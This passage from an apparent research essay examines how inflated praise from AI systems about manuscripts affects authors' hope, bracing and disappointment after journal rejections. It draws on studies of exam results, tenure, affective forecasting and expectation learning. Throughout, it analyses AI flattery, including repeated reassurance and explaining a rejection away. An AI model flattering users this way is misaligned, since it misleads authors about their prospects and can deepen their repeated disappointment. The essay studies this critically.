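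The formula is also too simple, because it implies that once aT passes the threshold, more hope is always better and an author would be best off certain of acceptance. In Gollier and Muermann's model, the best expectation can lie between no hope and certainty.

### Does hope make the wait better?

Waiting can be unpleasant whatever people expect. *Waiting for exam results can be awful* (Kalokerinos and Moeck, 2024) reports that students are more stressed while waiting for results than after finding out they have failed. But high expectations could still have a benefit if hopeful people feel less bad than others during the same wait.

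In *Anticipating One's Troubles*, Golub, Gilbert and Wilson (2009) tested this with a setup that resembles AI praise. In two experiments, 75 Harvard students took a personality test and waited for a psychologist to classify them as type A (the best), B or C (the worst). While they waited, a computer program showed some a 91% chance of being an A and others a 91% chance of being a C. A third group saw no forecast. The experimenters had warned that the program was sometimes wrong.

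Five minutes later, the students rated their happiness and disappointment, which the researchers combined into a scale from −12 to 12. Across both experiments, the average was 4.9 after a good forecast, 3.6 after none and 0.2 after a bad one. Most of the difference between the good and bad forecasts therefore came from the bad one making people feel worse. The good forecast's advantage over no forecast could be due to chance, which suggests that a could be quite low. But calibrated feedback is also a forecast, and an author who hears that the chance is only 10% may feel more like the students with the bad forecast. In that case, inflated praise would spare them some dread.

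The benefit may also disappear towards the end of the wait. Sweeny and Shepperd (2010), in *The costs of optimism and the benefits of pessimism*, found that students who predicted higher exam scores felt no better immediately before getting their results, after adjusting for their actual scores. In a field study by Golub and colleagues, about three days before results came out, more hopeful students did feel better (a correlation of 0.44). These findings are compatible if hope feels good days ahead but gives way to nerves at the last moment. The correlation may also arise because cheerful students predict better grades.

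### Bracing

If the author braces by lowering their expectations just before the decision, praise from months earlier might no longer matter when the letter comes.

In *The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations*, Villano, Kraus and colleagues (2024) followed 625 chemistry students through four or five exams each. The students predicted their grade within half an hour of finishing an exam and again two to four days later, just before seeing the grade. They lowered their prediction in 43% of cases, kept it the same in 45% and raised it in 12%. On average, predictions fell by 2.7 points out of 100.

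Some of this drop could reflect new information, such as from comparing answers with friends. Villano, Kraus and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the pattern, because new information should raise some predictions and lower others. Their argument assumes the first predictions weren't too high on average. Villano and Heller's chemistry students support that assumption, since their average prediction was almost exactly their average score.

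The best predictor of bracing was a recent disappointment. For every 10 points students had fallen short on the previous exam, they lowered their next prediction by about 1.2 points more. Students also braced more when they felt bad during the last two hours of the wait, had little confidence in their prediction or were new to the course's exams, but these links were much weaker. A writer who has been rejected many times may therefore brace more than a first-time author, who has no past rejections to weigh against the praise.

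Bracing cancels the effect of praise only if praised authors lower their expectations further than others do. If everyone's expectations drop by 10 points, the praised author's fall from 35% to 25% and the other author's from 15% to 5%. Both will be less disappointed, but their expectations still differ by 20 points.

Evidence on optimists suggests that the gap in expectations would remain even as people brace for bad news. Jarrett (2017), in *As news approaches, even optimists brace for the worst*, describes research on people awaiting exam results and other news. According to Sherkat's report for the University of California, none of the studies found that optimists and pessimists differed in their tendency to brace. But hope that came from a chatbot may be easier to give up than lifelong optimism.

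### Does bracing soften the blow?

In the study of 625 students, those who had lowered their predictions reported less negative emotion over the 12 hours after seeing their grade than those who had raised them. The difference was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for how far the grade was from the first prediction. But the benefit depended on the size of the disappointment and soon faded. In the first hour, lowering predictions helped students whose grades were up to 11 points below their first prediction. Eight to 12 hours after they saw their grade, it helped only those who had scored well above their first prediction.

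The study compared students who lowered their predictions with students who raised them, so the difference may partly reflect the harm of last-minute optimism. A student who raises a prediction from 75 to 85 and then scores 70 falls 15 points short instead of 5. The study also didn't randomise bracing, so students who lowered their predictions may have differed in other ways.

Bracing also seemed to interfere with learning. Students who lowered a prediction by 10 points were about 0.9 points less accurate in their first prediction for the next exam. Villano, Kraus and colleagues suggest that shifting expectations make it harder to work out what went wrong. Alternatively, students with erratic grades may both brace more and predict less accurately.

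Bracing looks more helpful in other research. For *Causes and Consequences of Expectation Trajectories*, Krizan and Sweeny surveyed Californians five times around a vote on legalising cannabis. When the measure failed, people who had given up their optimism beforehand were less disappointed, according to an article in The Psychologist. Well-informed voters were especially likely to lower their expectations, so some may have been responding to the news rather than bracing.

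*Two definitions of waiting well* (2016) followed 230 law graduates through the four-month wait for their California bar exam results. Their attempts to cope did little to reduce their distress. But those who had been anxious and pessimistic responded more productively to failure and more joyfully to success. According to ABA Journal's *Worrying has its benefits, study of law grads finds*, Sweeny, who led the study, told the New York Times that calm waiters were "shattered and paralyzed" by bad news.

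Golub and colleagues found no such advantage. In one experiment, all the students learned that they were a type C. Two minutes later, those who had seen the good forecast felt no worse than those who had seen the bad one. In the exam study, students' predictions had no detectable relationship with their feelings a day after seeing their grades, once the researchers accounted for the grades.

The studies measured expectations and feelings at different times:

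| Study | Expectation | Feelings after the news | Did lower expectations help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeny and Shepperd | Predicted score before feedback | After learning the score | Yes |
| *Two definitions of waiting well* | Pessimism, alongside anxiety and rumination, over four months | Shortly after the result | Yes |
| Golub and colleagues, laboratory | Computer forecast ten minutes before | Two minutes after | No detectable effect |
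| Golub and colleagues, exam | Prediction about three days before | About a day after | No detectable effect |
| Villano, Kraus and colleagues | Change between two predictions | Repeatedly for 12 hours | Briefly, for small shortfalls |

Timing can explain much of the disagreement over exams. In the 2020 exam study at the University of Miami, the emotional effect of a prediction error halved roughly every six to eight hours. At that rate, only about 6% to 13% of the effect would remain after a day, and Golub and colleagues probably had too few students (113) to detect it. Some of those students had presumably also changed their predictions by the time they saw their grades.

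The laboratory result is harder to explain by fading, because two minutes leaves little time for it. But only 13 students received the good forecast and 13 the bad one. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the good forecast could have made people feel up to 2.5 points worse after the bad news without the experiment detecting it. The same group had felt 5.7 points better while waiting. Golub and colleagues accept that expectations can matter just after an event, especially when something reminds people of what they expected. An author who reopens the old conversation with the AI system to tell it about the rejection would get that reminder.

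Expectations may not explain the bar exam result, because graduates who worried also made contingency plans. *Ready for the Worst* (Kalokerinos et al., 2022) examined bad feelings during the wait separately from expectations. It surveyed 101 first-year students ten times a day for nine days around the release of their grades. Students who felt worse beforehand reacted more strongly to their grades and reported more negative emotion five months later. Feeling bad in advance therefore doesn't seem to protect people, though having a plan for failure still might.

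### Early, late and repeated praise

An author's pleasure during the wait depends on what they believe throughout it, while their disappointment depends on what they believe when the letter arrives. Praise can therefore help or hurt depending on when it comes. The table uses the same illustrative weights as before, with *a* = 0.1 per month and a four-month wait.

| Praise | Average rise in estimate during the wait | Rise when the letter arrives | Net effect |
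|---|---|---|---|
| Early, fading steadily to nothing | 10 points | 0 points | +0.04 |
| Early and lasting | 20 points | 20 points | −0.11 |
| The evening before the decision | about 0 points | 20 points | −0.19 |
| Repeated, building from 20 to 40 points | 30 points | 40 points | −0.26 |

Early praise looks best if its effect wears off, but it also gives the author the most time to act on it, for instance by turning down paid work, and the table doesn't include losses from such decisions. Late praise leaves the author almost no time to enjoy the hope or brace for bad news.

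An AI system differs most from a friend or a teacher when it praises the same work repeatedly. An anxious author can ask about the same manuscript every night, and each reassuring answer may restore an expectation that would otherwise have fallen. This reassurance could do the most damage in the last few days of the wait, when people usually brace for bad news. Warren reports for the University of California that Sweeny's research suggests bracing works best late in the wait and loses its benefits if it starts too early. *Bracing Later and Coping Better* studied two more groups of bar exam candidates and found that those who were more mindful or practised meditation braced later and felt that they coped better.

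Unlike students and bar candidates, who usually know when their results will come out, authors can receive a journal's decision on any day. An author who opens an unexpected email from the journal has only seconds to brace for the news, which may not be enough. Bennett (2022), in *No evidence for short-timescale temporal declines in expectations*, found that people's expectations stayed flat during 12-second waits for the result of a gamble, although other researchers have seen declines over 20 to 30 minutes. If an AI system has overpraised the manuscript, realistic odds could still reduce the disappointment, but the author would need to hear them before the email arrives.

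## How long disappointment lasts and why people mispredict it

Inflated praise does lasting harm only if the extra disappointment it causes continues past the first few days. People's intuitions about how long disappointment lasts are often wrong. Affective forecasting research tests such intuitions by comparing the feelings people predict with those they later report. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad, but are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. The tendency to overestimate either is called the impact bias.

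### Professors who failed to get tenure

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) reported six studies of the bias in *Immune Neglect*. The best known is about tenure, a permanent academic post. At the University of Texas at Austin, 33 assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in general, on a scale from 1 to 7, at various times after getting tenure or being denied it. Another 67 people who had faced the decision in the previous ten years reported how happy they actually were.

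| Decision and time since | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness | People reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 | 25 |
| No tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 | 7 |
| Tenure, years six to ten | 5.65 | 5.82 | 22 |
| No tenure, years six to ten | 4.97 | 5.23 | 13 |

The assistant professors expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points over the first five years. The reported difference was 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

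Seven people are too few to show that failing to get tenure doesn't matter in the long run, though people often cite this study as evidence for that. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.7 to 1.7 points for the difference in happiness, so a substantial loss remains possible. The study also compares different people, and Gilbert and colleagues note that those who would take failure hardest may work hardest to avoid it. Those who fail would then tend to be people whom failure bothers less.

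The seven had also received their decision an average of 2.6 years earlier, so the study provides little evidence about the first few months. It does suggest a limit on the harm from praise. If losing a career post has only a modest effect after a few years, the part caused by having expected the post is probably even smaller.

### Explaining bad news away

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes of the bias and focus on one they call immune neglect. People have a "psychological immune system", a set of habits that make bad events hurt less, such as finding excuses, blaming the judge or deciding they never wanted the prize. People don't take these habits into account when they predict their feelings.

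A small election study shows this. In 1994, voters leaving a Texas polling station predicted how happy they would be a month after George W. Bush won or lost the race for governor. The researchers reached 25 of them again after Bush won. Supporters of the losing candidate had rated their happiness at 5.00 before the result and predicted it would fall to 4.07, but they reported 5.33. Their rating of Bush had also risen from 2.93 to 3.60 on a seven-point scale, although they had predicted no change and he had not yet taken office. The same people made the predictions and reported how they felt afterward, so differences between groups can't explain the error.

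The sixth study more closely resembles a journal's decision. Women students interviewed for a short job that paid $25, and all were rejected. Some believed that one business student had rejected them after hearing their answers to barely relevant questions. Others believed that three business students had independently judged them unfit after hearing their answers to relevant questions. The table shows changes in happiness from the start of the session, on a ten-point scale, for the 39 students who made predictions.

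| Who decided | Predicted for ten minutes later | Reported at once | Reported ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One poorly informed judge | −1.90 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Three well-informed judges | −2.00 | −0.68 | −1.26 |

Students expected rejection by a single judge to feel the same as rejection by a panel. Ten minutes later, those rejected by the judge were back to normal, while those rejected by the panel were not. This result is tentative because the test of whether predictions and experiences followed different patterns over time was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). But students who had made no predictions showed a similar difference.

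A rejection based on several expert reviews resembles the panel's decision, so an author may recover from it more slowly than these studies suggest on average. Gilbert and colleagues also argue that people start to rationalise an event only when it hurts enough. An author who expected rejection might therefore not rationalise it, while a praised author who feels worse might. In that case, their feelings would become more similar over time.

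### Thinking about nothing else

Another cause of the bias is focalism. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) define it as overestimating how much we will think about an event and underestimating how much everything else will affect us. A football fan who imagines a win forgets about deadlines at work and the car that needs fixing.

A simple formula shows how this can produce a large error:

average drop in mood = share of time spent thinking about the event × drop in mood at those times

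Suppose an author correctly predicts that they will feel 30 points worse on a 100-point scale whenever they think about the rejection. If they expect to think about it for 40% of the day, they predict an average drop of 12 points. If they think about it for only 5% of the day, the average drop is 1.5 points. They overestimated the effect on their mood eightfold because they overestimated how much time they would spend thinking about it.

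*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes a study by Wilson and others that supports this account. College football fans who overestimated how much they would think about a game also overestimated its effect on their happiness. The error shrank but did not disappear when fans first considered what else they would be doing that week.

### Is the question to blame?

Levine and colleagues argue that researchers have exaggerated the bias through the way they ask about feelings. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". Later they report how happy they are in general, without any mention of the event. Many people may think the first question is about their feelings towards the event they have just imagined, in which case their prediction and their later report would be about different things.

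To check, Levine and colleagues asked 99 students how happy they would feel in general three days after their candidate won an election, then asked how they had understood the question. Depending on the answer options, 75% or 81% thought it meant how happy they would be about the result.

The wording of the later question also made a large difference to how accurate people's predictions seemed. Before the 2008 US presidential election, 394 students with a preferred candidate predicted how they would feel if Barack Obama won. One to three days after he did, half reported how happy they were in general and half how happy they were about his victory. Among supporters of his opponent, John McCain, those asked about their general happiness had overestimated the effect by 1.44 standard deviations, while those asked about the victory had predicted their feelings almost exactly. Across both candidates'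 supporters, the correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 with the specific question and 0.30 with the general one.

Levine and colleagues then pooled 84 forecasting studies with 9,870 participants. The table gives the average overestimate in standard deviations.

| Question about actual feelings | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| In general, after a delay | 0.80 |
| In general, immediately after the event | 0.16 |
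| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 |

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis omitted contrary studies, misclassified others, miscoded some results and included experiments designed to reduce the bias. Levine, Lench and colleagues report in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) that Wilson and Gilbert's corrections raise the overestimate for questions about the event. It rises from 0.37 to 0.53 when measured after a delay. When measured immediately after the event, it rises from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 if the most disputed studies are left out.

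The rise for delayed questions comes from leaving out experiments designed to reduce the bias, and that for immediate questions comes from recoding four studies. Each category contained only seven studies, so a few such decisions can change the average a lot. We therefore can't conclude from the pooled results that people predict the intensity of their feelings without bias. But even when Levine and colleagues accepted most of the disputed coding, the overestimate was larger for general questions asked after a delay.

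Part of the argument was over what counts as a delay. Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to count two minutes as a delay, because people are obviously still thinking about what has just happened. Levine and colleagues tested this with a news story about a child's death. People who had read only a summary rated how bad they expected the full story to make them feel at 4.92 out of 9. Those who read the full story reported 4.33 immediately afterwards, 3.41 if they first answered two questions about how well written and absorbing it was, and 2.93 if they first watched a two-minute neutral video. So even a brief distraction before people report their feelings can make an accurate prediction look like a clear overestimate.

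The experiments that varied the question but kept the event the same are more convincing than either side's version of the pooled data. They show that wording accounts for much, but not all, of the bias in predictions of general happiness. In a study of exam grades, students who did worse than expected had overestimated the damage to their general happiness by 1.94 points on a 9-point scale. With two extra questions to clarify the meaning, the overestimate was 0.63 points, still more than chance would explain.

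People therefore seem to know roughly how bad they will feel when they think about a rejection, but overestimate how often and how long they will feel that way. *Using emotion to guide decisions* supports this with studies of real choices, including medical students' ranking of hospital training programmes, in which participants predicted the intensity of their emotions more accurately than their frequency or duration. But *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* cites exceptions in which people underestimated how strongly they would feel.

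### Life satisfaction five years later

A large German survey avoids drawing attention to the event. Every year, participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and predicted what it would be in five years. In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2015) used more than 180,000 of these interviews, from 1991 to 2004, to compare what people predicted shortly after a major event with the satisfaction they reported five years later. They used each person's other answers to remove stable differences between people, such as a gloomy temperament.

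Widowed people underestimated their future satisfaction by 0.63 points on average. People who had lost a job or become disabled were also too pessimistic, while newly married people were too optimistic. Levine and colleagues' criticism doesn't apply in its usual form because neither question mentioned the event.

Odermatt and Stutzer distinguish two sources of error. First, people may project their present feelings into the future. In a simplified version of their model:

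prediction = (1 − w) × later satisfaction + w × present satisfaction

Here w is the weight people wrongly give to their current feelings when they predict future ones. If an author's life satisfaction is 5 just after a rejection and will recover to 7, a weight of 0.5 gives a prediction of 6, which is one point too low.

Second, people may misjudge how their circumstances will change. Suppose the author also sees a 50% chance of finding another publisher, which would add one point, and so includes half a point for it in the prediction. If no publisher appears, that half point is an overestimate, and the total error shrinks from −1 to −0.5.

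To separate adaptation from changed circumstances, Odermatt and Stutzer looked at people who were in the same situation five years later. Those who were still widowed or disabled had made errors similar to those in the full sample, so unexpected remarriage or recovery can't fully explain the errors. These people had apparently adapted more than they expected. The exception was people who stayed unemployed. They may have underestimated how much they would adapt but also expected to find a job, and these two errors would offset each other.

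In a later version with the same title, Stutzer and Odermatt (2017) added separation and divorce. They found signs that people had not foreseen how much they would adapt to widowhood, unemployment, disability and marriage, but no such signs for the two new events. People therefore often recover faster than they expect, but not always. All of these events are much larger than a journal rejection. The comparison also begins after the event, so it can't show whether people who had been more hopeful beforehand recovered more slowly.

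### Predicted distress as a measure of harm

Researchers could show some authors inflated praise and others calibrated feedback, then ask both groups to imagine a rejection letter. This would be much easier than waiting for real rejections, but the answers would probably exaggerate the effect on well-being a month later. Outsiders judging the harm, such as journalists or regulators, may make the same mistake if they picture the author reading the letter and forget the rest of the author's month. This last point is an extrapolation, since the studies described here asked people about their own feelings.

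Predicted distress can distort a comparison between groups because the prediction error can vary between them. If both groups overestimated their distress by the same amount, the difference between them would still be right. In the job study, however, students predicted that their feelings ten minutes after the two kinds of rejection would differ by only 0.10 points, but the actual difference was 1.26. A researcher who relied on the predictions would have concluded that the type of rejection didn't matter. In the tenure study, by contrast, the predicted difference was large and the reported difference was small.

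Praise could also change the prediction directly. An author who has just read that their manuscript is excellent may expect another journal to accept it quickly, and so predict a milder reaction to the first rejection. In Odermatt and Stutzer's terms, the praise would have raised the expected chance of better circumstances. The forecast would then make praise appear to soften the rejection, whether or not another journal accepted the manuscript.

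Predictions are more defensible as a guide to how an author will feel while thinking about the rejection. Even then, predictions that are accurate on average can be far off for individuals. In Levine and colleagues' exam study, students' average prediction of how they would feel about their grades was close to the average they later reported, but individual students' predicted and reported feelings correlated at only 0.31. Such forecasts would be a poor way to identify the authors most at risk.

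### Rejections that are hard to explain

Findings of fast recovery might not apply to a rejection that follows confident praise. Wilson and Gilbert have proposed that people adapt to events by explaining them. A person attends to an event, reacts to it, explains it, and then thinks about it less, so the feeling weakens. People think longer about events that are unexpected or hard to explain, and their feelings about those events stay strong for longer.

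On this account, praise could slow recovery by making rejection more surprising, and the surprise grows with the author's expectation of success. Information theory measures the surprise of an event in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. A rejection carries 0.23 bits of surprise for an author who expected a 15% chance of acceptance, 0.62 bits at 35%, and 1.74 bits at 70%. Even the author at 35% thought rejection was more likely than acceptance, and so would have little to puzzle over. On this account, praise is more worrying when it makes someone confident of success.

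Praise also affects how people can explain a failure, which could either prolong or shorten their disappointment. A praised author who gets a two-line rejection may keep wondering how an excellent manuscript could fail. But the rejection is no longer puzzling if the author concludes that the chatbot flatters everyone. The author can also decide that the journal was wrong and use the praise as evidence, the sort of rationalisation that helped students recover from the single judge's decision.

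However, an explanation doesn't always comfort people. In the job study, the panel's rejection was the easier one to understand because three informed people had agreed on it, but it hurt for longer. Detailed reviews might likewise end an author's confusion but make the decision harder to dismiss. A study could separate these effects by recording whether authors received reasons for the rejection and whether they accepted those reasons.

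### Following people after the news

The most direct test would record people's expectations before bad news and their well-being weeks or months afterwards. None of the studies described here quite does this. The tenure study covered ten years but did not record how confident the former assistant professors had been. Kalokerinos and colleagues' five-month follow-up of first-year students linked later distress to bad feelings before the grades came out, but feeling bad is different from expecting a low grade.

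Levine and colleagues' exam study comes closest, although it stopped after a week. Two weeks before a psychology exam, 181 students stated the grade they expected. 60% expected a grade in the A range but 18% got one, and 77% did worse than they had expected. Two to seven days after seeing their grades, the students reported how happy they were in general and then how happy they were about the grade.

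The disappointment was still there when students thought about the exam. Among students who answered the two extra clarifying questions, those who did worse than expected rated their happiness about the grade at 4.04 out of 9, compared with 6.33 for those who got what they expected and 7.78 for those who did better. But across the whole study, general happiness averaged about 6.2 both for students who did worse than expected and for the others. This fits the finding that the effect of an exam surprise on mood halves within hours. An author could likewise stay unhappy about a rejection for a week without being noticeably less happy overall.

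The result is evidence against a large effect on general happiness, but the study could have missed a smaller one because only 41 students met or beat their expectations. By a rough calculation, doing worse than expected could have lowered general happiness by up to about 0.7 points without the study detecting it. As in the other exam studies, cheerful students may also have predicted higher grades, which could hide a fall in happiness, and students who fell short had usually received lower grades too.

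## What people do and learn after an inflated expectation fails

After a rejection, an author can revise the manuscript, send it to another journal, start something else or give up. They can also ask the AI system that praised the manuscript what went wrong. These choices affect whether the inflated expectation causes one disappointment or several, and how much time and money the author spends on the manuscript.

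### Three responses to a failed expectation

Panitz, Endres and colleagues (2021), in *A Revised Framework for the Investigation of Expectation Update Versus Maintenance*, describe a model called ViolEx 2.0, short for "violated expectations". It distinguishes three responses, which for an author who had estimated a 35% chance might look like this:

- **Revising the expectation.** The author lowers the estimate for the next journal to 25%, or keeps it at 35% but feels less sure of it.
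- **Explaining the result away.** The author keeps the estimate and discounts the rejection. They might discredit the evidence ("the reviewer only skimmed it") or redefine what they had expected ("I really just wanted comments").
- **Acting to make the expectation come true.** The author rewrites the weak chapters or chooses a less selective journal.

Panitz and colleagues call these accommodation, immunisation and assimilation. Assimilation means something different here than in satisfaction research. In ViolEx 2.0 it also includes avoiding situations that could disprove the expectation, so an author who never submits again could be protecting a high opinion of the book.

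Orphal and Pinquart (2025), in *Coping with failures*, asked 292 adults, nearly all in Germany, how they would respond to 18 imaginary failures. In one, a learner of Spanish expects to chat with native speakers, then travels to Latin America and understands very little. Participants rated trying harder "very likely" most often, in 33% of ratings, compared with 20% for lowering the expectation and 14% for explaining the failure away.

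The stories varied in how much the goal mattered and in the person's past results. When the goal was important, the odds of a higher rating were 39% higher for trying harder and 21% lower for lowering the expectation. Past success made people more inclined to explain a failure away, and past failure made them more willing to lower the expectation. But together the measured factors explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

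People may also act differently when the failure is real. University Affairs' *Student grades* describes research on students whose marks fell short of their goals. The gaps narrowed later in the course, partly because students studied more but mostly because they lowered their goals. The result suggests that people overestimate how often they will respond to failure with more effort, although a goal isn't quite an expectation.

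### Learning more from good news

The exam research suggests that people revise their expectations unevenly. In a 2023 study in *Science Advances*, Villano and colleagues found that 625 chemistry students changed their expectations more after better-than-expected grades than after worse-than-expected ones. If authors instead revised their expectations accurately after each decision, inflated praise would soon stop mattering.

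Vandendriessche and Palminteri note that this bias towards good news was weaker in students with symptoms of anxiety or depression. According to the University of Miami's *How we learn from being wrong can lead to anxiety*, more pessimistic students tended to lower their next prediction even after a grade slightly better than predicted. This way of learning made their predictions less accurate and predicted later symptoms of anxiety. The bias may therefore be part of healthy learning, even though it leaves expectations too high.

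A simple learning rule shows how much too high:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation)

Here α is the learning rate, the share of the surprise that the person takes into account. Let it be α₊ after good surprises and α₋ after bad ones. If a journal accepts a share q of an author's submissions, the expectation b settles, on average, where the upward and downward changes balance:

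α₊q(1 − b) = α₋(1 − q)b

If the true chance of acceptance is 10% and the author learns equally from acceptances and rejections, the author's expectation, b, settles at 10%. If the author learns twice as much from acceptances as from rejections, b settles at about 18%, and at three times as much, 25%. The author would have to learn nearly five times as much from acceptances to keep expecting 35%. These ratios are illustrative, but they suggest that a moderate bias would slow the correction of inflated expectations without preventing it.

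Reaching that balance would also take many submissions. Students get four exam grades in a semester, whereas an author may get two or three decisions in a year, most of them rejections. Until a paper is accepted, the author has no good surprises to overreact to, and the estimate keeps falling.

### When the praise continues

An AI system can interrupt that fall in expectation by praising the manuscript again. Suppose five journals reject the manuscript in turn, and each rejection lowers the author's expectation by a fifth. The table shows the author's expectation before each decision.

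| Feedback | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 15% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 0.50 |
| Praise before the first submission only | 35% | 28% | 22% | 18% | 14% | 1.18 |
| Praise before every submission | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 1.75 |

The last column totals the disappointment in the units used earlier for Bell's model, where 1 is the disappointment of an author who was certain of acceptance and got rejected. Praise adds only 0.20 units to the first rejection, but repeated praise adds a total of 1.25 over five rejections. A study that followed authors only until their first rejection would miss most of the added disappointment.

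The table is based on the assumption that a fifth rejection can hurt as much as the first. But authors may get used to rejection, and students in the exam research braced themselves more after a recent disappointment. No experiment has tested whether repeated AI praise keeps expectations high through a series of real failures.

An expectation inflated by AI praise could survive a failure. *Expectations do not need to be accurate to be maintained* notes that a single failure is less likely to change an expectation that past experience has often confirmed. Twenty conversations in which an assistant calls a manuscript excellent could feel like confirmation, even though no editor has confirmed that judgment. If the author then pastes in a rejection letter and the assistant replies that the journal was a poor fit, the author can explain the result away. This might ease the first disappointment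 but lead to another.

Repeated praise could also make people want more of it. *A computational framework to study the etiology of grandiose narcissism* describes simulations in which parental praise and overvaluation led to sharp swings in self-esteem and a desire for recognition that kept growing. But the simulations were built from existing theories of narcissism, so they show what those theories imply and don't test how real people respond to praise.

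### When the user stops believing the AI

A rejected author might instead conclude that the AI flatters everyone. Their estimate would then return to 15%, and later rejections would hurt no more than they would have after calibrated feedback.

A single rejection gives the author little reason to reach this conclusion. The selective assistant in the earlier Bayesian example praised 30% of weak manuscripts, and its praise implied a 35% chance of acceptance. Suppose the author thinks it equally likely that the assistant is selective or that it praises everything. A praised manuscript will probably be rejected either way, with a 65% chance if the assistant is selective and an 85% chance if it praises everything. One rejection therefore raises the author's estimate of the probability that it praises everything only from 50% to 57%.

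Authors can learn much more by giving the assistant something they know is bad. A selective assistant would praise it 30% of the time and a flattering one always would, so praise raises the suspicion of flattery from 50% to 77%. The ChatGPT user who deliberately proposed bad business ideas ran this kind of test. Panitz and colleagues call such behaviour experimentation, because the aim is to get valid information whether or not it confirms the expectation. Asking about the same manuscript again doesn't count as experimentation, since both kinds of assistant would probably repeat their praise.

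Losing trust in the AI also harms an author who then ignores its accurate criticism. An author who sees the rejection as evidence that they lack talent may keep trusting the AI about the next book.

### Inflated self-views over several years

The longest studies concern people who overrated themselves with no AI involved. Science News' *Self-illusions come back to bite students* describes two studies that psychologists Richard Robins and Jennifer Beer published in 2001. In the first, 360 students worked in teams of five and then ranked everyone's contributions. About a third ranked themselves far higher than their teammates did. Only these students felt much happier after the task. They usually knew that their teammates had a lower opinion of them, but dismissed it as inaccurate.

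The second study is closer to the author's case because it concerned expectations. Robins and Beer followed 508 undergraduates and interviewed most of them every year until their final year. Some expected much higher grades than their school records and test scores justified. These students felt good at first, but their self-esteem and their interest in their studies declined each year. They got no better grades than other students and were no more likely to graduate.

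Taylor et al. (2003), who take a more favourable view of positive illusions, describe the decline as happening while the evidence against students' inflated self-assessments became clear. That fits the hypothesis about AI praise, but the students who overrated themselves also scored higher on narcissism, which could have caused both the high expectations and the later loss of interest. Part of the decline may also be statistical, because people who start with unusually high scores tend to score closer to average later, whatever happens in between.

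Later studies of students have had mixed results. *Long-Term Costs of Inflated Self-Estimate on Academic Performance among Adolescent Students* followed 308 students learning a second language for two years. Those who overestimated themselves did marginally better on the first assessment but worse on the second and third. Chung, Schriber and Robins (2016), in *Positive illusions in the academic context*, followed 264 students through four years of college. Students came to overrate themselves more or less over time, depending on the measure. Overrating tended to look beneficial when students compared themselves with the average student, but this measure can wrongly include good students who correctly say they are above average.

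### Mistaken expectations about money

De Meza and Dawson (2021), in *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be*, avoided that weakness by comparing each person's expectations with what happened. They used 18 years of a British survey in which people said how they expected their finances to change and later reported whether they had improved. For each of 1,601 people, they averaged the expectations, the outcomes and two measures of well-being: life satisfaction on a seven-point scale and a psychological distress questionnaire.

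They fitted a curve of the kind used in polynomial regression. For people whose finances had on average stayed the same, the curve for life satisfaction was:

change in life satisfaction = 0.22E − 0.95E²

E runs from −1 for someone who always expected to be worse off to 1 for someone who always expected to be better off.

| Average expectation (E) | Difference in life satisfaction from a realist |
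|---|---|
| −1 | −1.17 |
| −0.5 | −0.35 |
| 0.1 | +0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.13 |
| 1 | −0.73 |

The most extreme optimists had 13.5% lower life satisfaction than realists and 11.8% more distress. The most extreme pessimists were worse off, with 21.8% lower satisfaction and 37.2% more distress. People with slightly optimistic expectations did best on both measures. If expectations caused these differences, slightly inflated praise would do almost no harm, and could help a pessimist by moving them closer to realism.

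De Meza and Dawson acknowledge that mistaken financial expectations may not be what lowers well-being. Happier people might expect more, but well-being should then keep rising with optimism, and it didn't. Adjusting for personality made little difference. Cognitive ability could still play a part, and *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* examines its relationship with the same kind of financial error. The analysis compares people with the same financial outcomes, so it would miss any benefit of optimism that comes from improving those outcomes. It also can't separate disappointment from the effects of bad decisions, such as borrowing against a pay rise that never comes.

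### Trying again after repeated failure

Many people keep trying to diet, exercise or quit smoking despite repeated failure. Polivy and Herman (2002), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, call this cycle the false-hope syndrome. They argue that people expect to change more, faster and more easily than is realistic, and expect too much benefit from the change. In *The False-Hope Syndrome*, they add that starting again makes people feel in control and optimistic, and that these feelings override the lessons of past failures. An AI system that responds enthusiastically to each new plan could strengthen those feelings.

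*Effects of resolving to change one's own behavior* tested part of the theory in 2009. The researchers randomly assigned people to exercise more, meditate to reduce stress, or change nothing. Those in the exercise group had higher expectations immediately after committing to the change, and both the exercise and meditation groups did less well than they had expected. The theory had predicted that people with higher expectations would have worse outcomes, but they did not.

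This supports the claim that new attempts can inflate expectations, but not that inflated expectations make people fail. It also leaves open whether the failures hurt more. The theory had critics from the start. *"False" Hope* (2002) reviewed three common objections to such hope, including that it rests on illusions and that it leads people to choose poor strategies, and concluded that the evidence supported none of them.

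### Does praise make failure harder to bear?

Unlike the studies of self-views, experiments with children involve praise from others. These experiments are the usual source for the claim that praising the person ("You are brilliant") reduces resilience after failure.

The best-known experiment is by Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck (1998). Children solved an easy set of puzzles and heard that they had done well. Some were then praised for being smart and others for working hard. After a much harder set, the experimenter told them that they had done a lot worse. On a final set of fairly easy puzzles, the children praised for hard work scored about 1.3 standard deviations higher than those praised for being smart. AFT's *Does Developing a Growth Mindset Help Students Learn?* adds that, when offered a choice, those praised for intelligence picked easy problems, while those praised for effort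 picked difficult ones they could learn from.

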